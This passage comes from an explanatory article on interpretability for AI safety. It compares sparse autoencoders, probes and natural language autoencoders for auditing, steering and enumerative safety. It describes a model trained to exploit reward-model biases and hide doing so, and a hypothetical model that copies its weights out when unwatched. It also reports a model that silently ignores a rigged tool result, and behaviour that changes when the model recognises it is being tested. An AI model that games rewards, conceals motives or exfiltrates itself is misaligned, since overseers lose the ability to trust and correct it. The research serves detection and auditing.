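The pragmatic goal doesn't formally require any of this, but some of its uses do. Anthropic's researchers subtracted the direction for recognising tests to learn how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. If the same direction had also made the model generally careful, subtracting it would have produced more bad behaviour for an unrelated reason, and the 8% would have been misleading. Google DeepMind's post says a core difficulty is checking that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test and not from side effects. Researchers need to know that the direction has only one relevant role in this measurement,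 even if they never decompose the rest of the network.

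## How much monosemanticity safety uses require

Safety uses differ in which of the properties bundled together as "monosemanticity" they depend on.

### Listing every unit

The most demanding use is to list everything a network can represent and check that nothing on the list is dangerous. Researchers call this plan enumerative safety. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues called it the most promising path they saw to showing that a model will never behave in certain harmful ways, such as deliberately deceiving people. Testing alone can't show this, because a model may behave well on every input testers try and badly on another.

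Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives a similar reason. Machine learning usually measures average performance over a set of inputs, whereas "a model will never lie" is a claim about all inputs, including ones unlike anything in training. Since nobody can check every input, Olah suggests that it might be possible to support such a claim by checking every feature instead, though he calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

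The plan works only if the list is complete. Rare features are the most likely to be missing from an SAE's dictionary, because leaving them out adds little to its average error, and a dangerous behaviour could well be rare. Each latent's meaning also has to stay the same across texts, because an analyst checks a label on some texts and then relies on it for all others. If a dictionary has 100,000 latents and 99.9% of the labels are right, 100 labels are wrong, and nobody knows which. Even a correct label may not be enough, because absorption can leave a latent inactive on some inputs it appears to cover.

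Safety uses require the analyst to know every meaning of every unit, but strictly speaking, a unit can have more than one. A neuron that responds to cats and cars isn't a problem if the analyst knows it responds to nothing else. Monosemanticity makes the analyst's task easier because each unit has only one meaning to find. Nanda doubts that researchers can guarantee they have understood all of a neuron, which is a problem whether or not the neuron is monosemantic. The units also don't have to be canonical. A dictionary with one latent for dogs would serve as well as one with a latent for each breed, if both were complete.

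A harmful plan could still pass the check by combining harmless units. Suppose a model would copy its weights to an outside server when nobody was watching. The plan might use units for file transfers, passwords and weekends, all of which an IT support assistant needs. With 100,000 units there are about 5 billion pairs and 167 trillion groups of three. The network's weights rule out many of these combinations, but nobody could inspect the rest one at a time.

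Conversely, a harmless model may contain units that look dangerous. A model that couldn't represent deception would struggle to summarise a crime novel. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the absence of a deception feature isn't quite what they want to establish, and suggest showing instead that deception features play no part in particular circuits. Showing this would require an analyst to understand how the units are connected, so even a perfectly monosemantic dictionary would be only a first step.

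### Detecting a known property

Researchers who know what they are looking for can train a linear probe on labelled examples. The probe can work if the information is readable from the activations, even if no single unit represents it. In Olah's example, a layer has detectors for a dog's snout, fur and eyes but not yet one for its head, and a probe can combine these to detect dog heads. Olah warns that this doesn't show the layer has a dog-head feature, but the probe is good enough for someone who only wants an alarm when a dog appears.

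SAE latents could still make better probes. If each latent stands for one concept, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to pick up irrelevant details of its training examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the activation at the last token. They trained ordinary probes directly on this activation, and SAE probes on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

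For each task, the researchers picked whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes as an additional option and compared the results on fresh test data. With plenty of balanced examples, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the score if it sometimes does best on the validation data by luck.

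SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement when training data was poor, which is where they were expected to help most. This held at every setting the researchers tried, including training sets as small as two examples, classes as rare as 5%, and data with up to half the examples mislabelled. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often generalised worse than an ordinary probe. In a task about mentions of living rooms, the eight latents that best separated the classes included one for living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. A probe that kept only the most relevant latent did better on the changed texts, so the larger set had included some misleading latents. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which early results favoured SAEs, but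 the advantage disappeared once the researchers found a strong simple method.

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task closer to safety, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's safety training) that the probes hadn't seen. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new prompts, while probes that used a single latent did worse. Adding more latents closed most of the gap, but these probes lost more accuracy on the new prompts than the ordinary probe did, the opposite of what the team had expected.

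Detection therefore doesn't require monosemantic units, but the comparison is weaker evidence about whether SAEs find such units. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in reply to the post that even a perfect dictionary might not give better probes. Another commenter pointed out that an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that an ordinary probe lacks. The network might also have a unit for something close, but not identical, to what the researchers meant by harmful intent. A probe that relied on this unit would do worse than one trained on the researchers' labels, even if the unit were monosemantic.

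Probes have a different weakness because they need labeled examples. People can label a request as harmful or harmless by reading it. It is harder to collect examples that separate what a model treats as true from what it predicts a person will accept as true, because the two usually coincide. A probe trained on examples where they coincide could learn either one.

### Finding unknown problems

An auditor who is looking for problems that nobody has thought of can't train a probe, because she has no property to label. She needs readable leads. An SAE can supply some of these, and it showed Smith and colleagues that formatting differences, such as closing brackets, gave away the answer in their own dataset. (Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose similar flaws.)

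In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that uses no dictionary of units at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, $V$, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it, typically about 500 tokens long. The second, $R$, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises

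$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

As with an SAE, no term in this loss measures meaning, and the two copies could lower it by developing a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of texts, then penalise descriptions that drift too far from that starting point. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the copies seem to make little use of a private code. The reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

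A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the whole activation, so nobody has to decide how finely to divide it or whether each part has one meaning. But the descriptions can be false. For example, one description of an activation from a rhyme about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. The descriptions were right more often about the general theme than about specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more often right.

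The researchers tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included invented documents about a fictional study that listed 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then questioned the model and examined its activations with various tools. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model's odd habits came from exploiting what it had learned about the flaws of reward models.

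According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE revealed latents for particular habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive. Those latents may well have been monosemantic, but the agent still lacked a description of what connected them.

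This result comes from one model with one planted motive, and the NLA had some advantages. The researchers built it from the altered model, so training on the invented documents had already shaped its weights, although the text used to train the NLA didn't include them. The choice of layer also mattered, as an NLA for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented study, they often found it almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that in earlier audits of this model, agents with an SAE could succeed if the SAE had been trained on the same data as the model. A dictionary of separate units can therefore help an audit when it includes the relevant concept.

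NLAs have also helped with a problem that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt gave any clear reason to. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

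An audit can tolerate false descriptions because the auditor checks each lead before acting on it. But she learns little from finding nothing. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and each attempt has a 12% chance of finding one if it exists. One failed attempt should lower her estimate only from 50% to about 47%. So an audit can't replace enumerative safety, even though it is far more practical.

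Marks suspects that many people were excited about SAEs because they hoped for enumerative safety, and he thinks those people have the most reason to be disappointed. He argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. For audits, the results with NLAs support his argument.

### Steering and removing behaviour

Steering requires a direction that changes the target behaviour and little else. A direction that detects a property may not do this. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post reported that, in earlier experiments, directions found by linear probes classified well but didn't work for steering. In those experiments, subtracting one class's average activation from the other's gave a direction that worked for both.

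Researchers can even steer a model without choosing a unit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an NLA's description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation partway through a couplet and replaced its references to a rabbit with references to a mouse. They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When the addition was strong enough, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though this worked cleanly only about half the time.

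The argument for separate units is stronger when researchers want to remove one feature from a model and keep another. If the deceptive texts in a training set are also more formal, a direction that separates them from honest texts will include formality, and subtracting that direction will change the model's tone. With a separate unit for formality, a researcher could notice the overlap and avoid changing the tone.

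Marks describes an experiment of this kind, in which he and his colleagues used SAE latents to stop a classifier of people's biographies from relying on gender. They didn't need labelled examples that isolated gender, because they could recognise the relevant latents from the text that activated them. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, and Marks accepts that this makes the task less impressive. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise much in practice, since researchers could put the same effort into collecting better data.

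Removing a capability also requires finding every part of the network that supports it. Kantamneni and colleagues cite two studies that compared switching off or otherwise intervening on latents with simpler methods. In one, switching off latents was better at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data was scarce. In the other, intervening on latents was worse at removing knowledge about biological weapons. A regular expression is easy to recognise and may need only a few latents, whereas knowledge of biology is probably spread over many, including some that the model also needs to answer harmless questions.

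Overlap between units can cause side effects that their labels don't predict. In the 2026 conference paper *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues report that interference between seemingly unrelated features recurs across different models and affects their behaviour, and that the models mostly fail to recognise the connection. Testing a steering method on several models may therefore not average out these side effects. NLAs start as copies of the model, so they may also be unable to describe these connections, which is a reason not to rely on them entirely.

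### Explaining one decision

An explanation of a single decision has to identify what caused the decision. In one test, researchers required Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had calculated the answer before it used the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE latent contributed to a particular output. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than a latent for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's result.

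Separate units were useful here because they let the researchers trace the two candidate answers through the network. An NLA can't do this, since it describes one activation at a time and doesn't show how the model combines information across layers. A reader also can't tell which part of the activation led to a given statement in the description. But the latents needed clear roles only within this one task, as in causal abstraction.

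### Requirements for each use

| Use | What the analysis must cover | Where a unit's meaning must hold | Must people be able to read it? | Does it need separate units? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing every unit to rule out danger | The whole network, including connections between units | On every possible input | Yes | Yes, with every meaning of each one known |
| Detecting a known property from labelled examples | That property | On the inputs the detector will monitor | No | No |
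| Finding unknown problems | As much as possible, though gaps are tolerable | Nowhere in particular, if auditors check each lead | Yes | No, but they can help |
| Steering a behaviour | One direction with the desired effect | Wherever researchers apply the change | No | Only from things the change should leave alone |
| Removing a capability or a bias | Every part that supports it | Wherever people use the changed model | Yes, if there are no labelled examples | Yes, from whatever the model should keep |
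| Explaining one decision | The main causes of that decision | On that input | Yes | Yes, for those causes |
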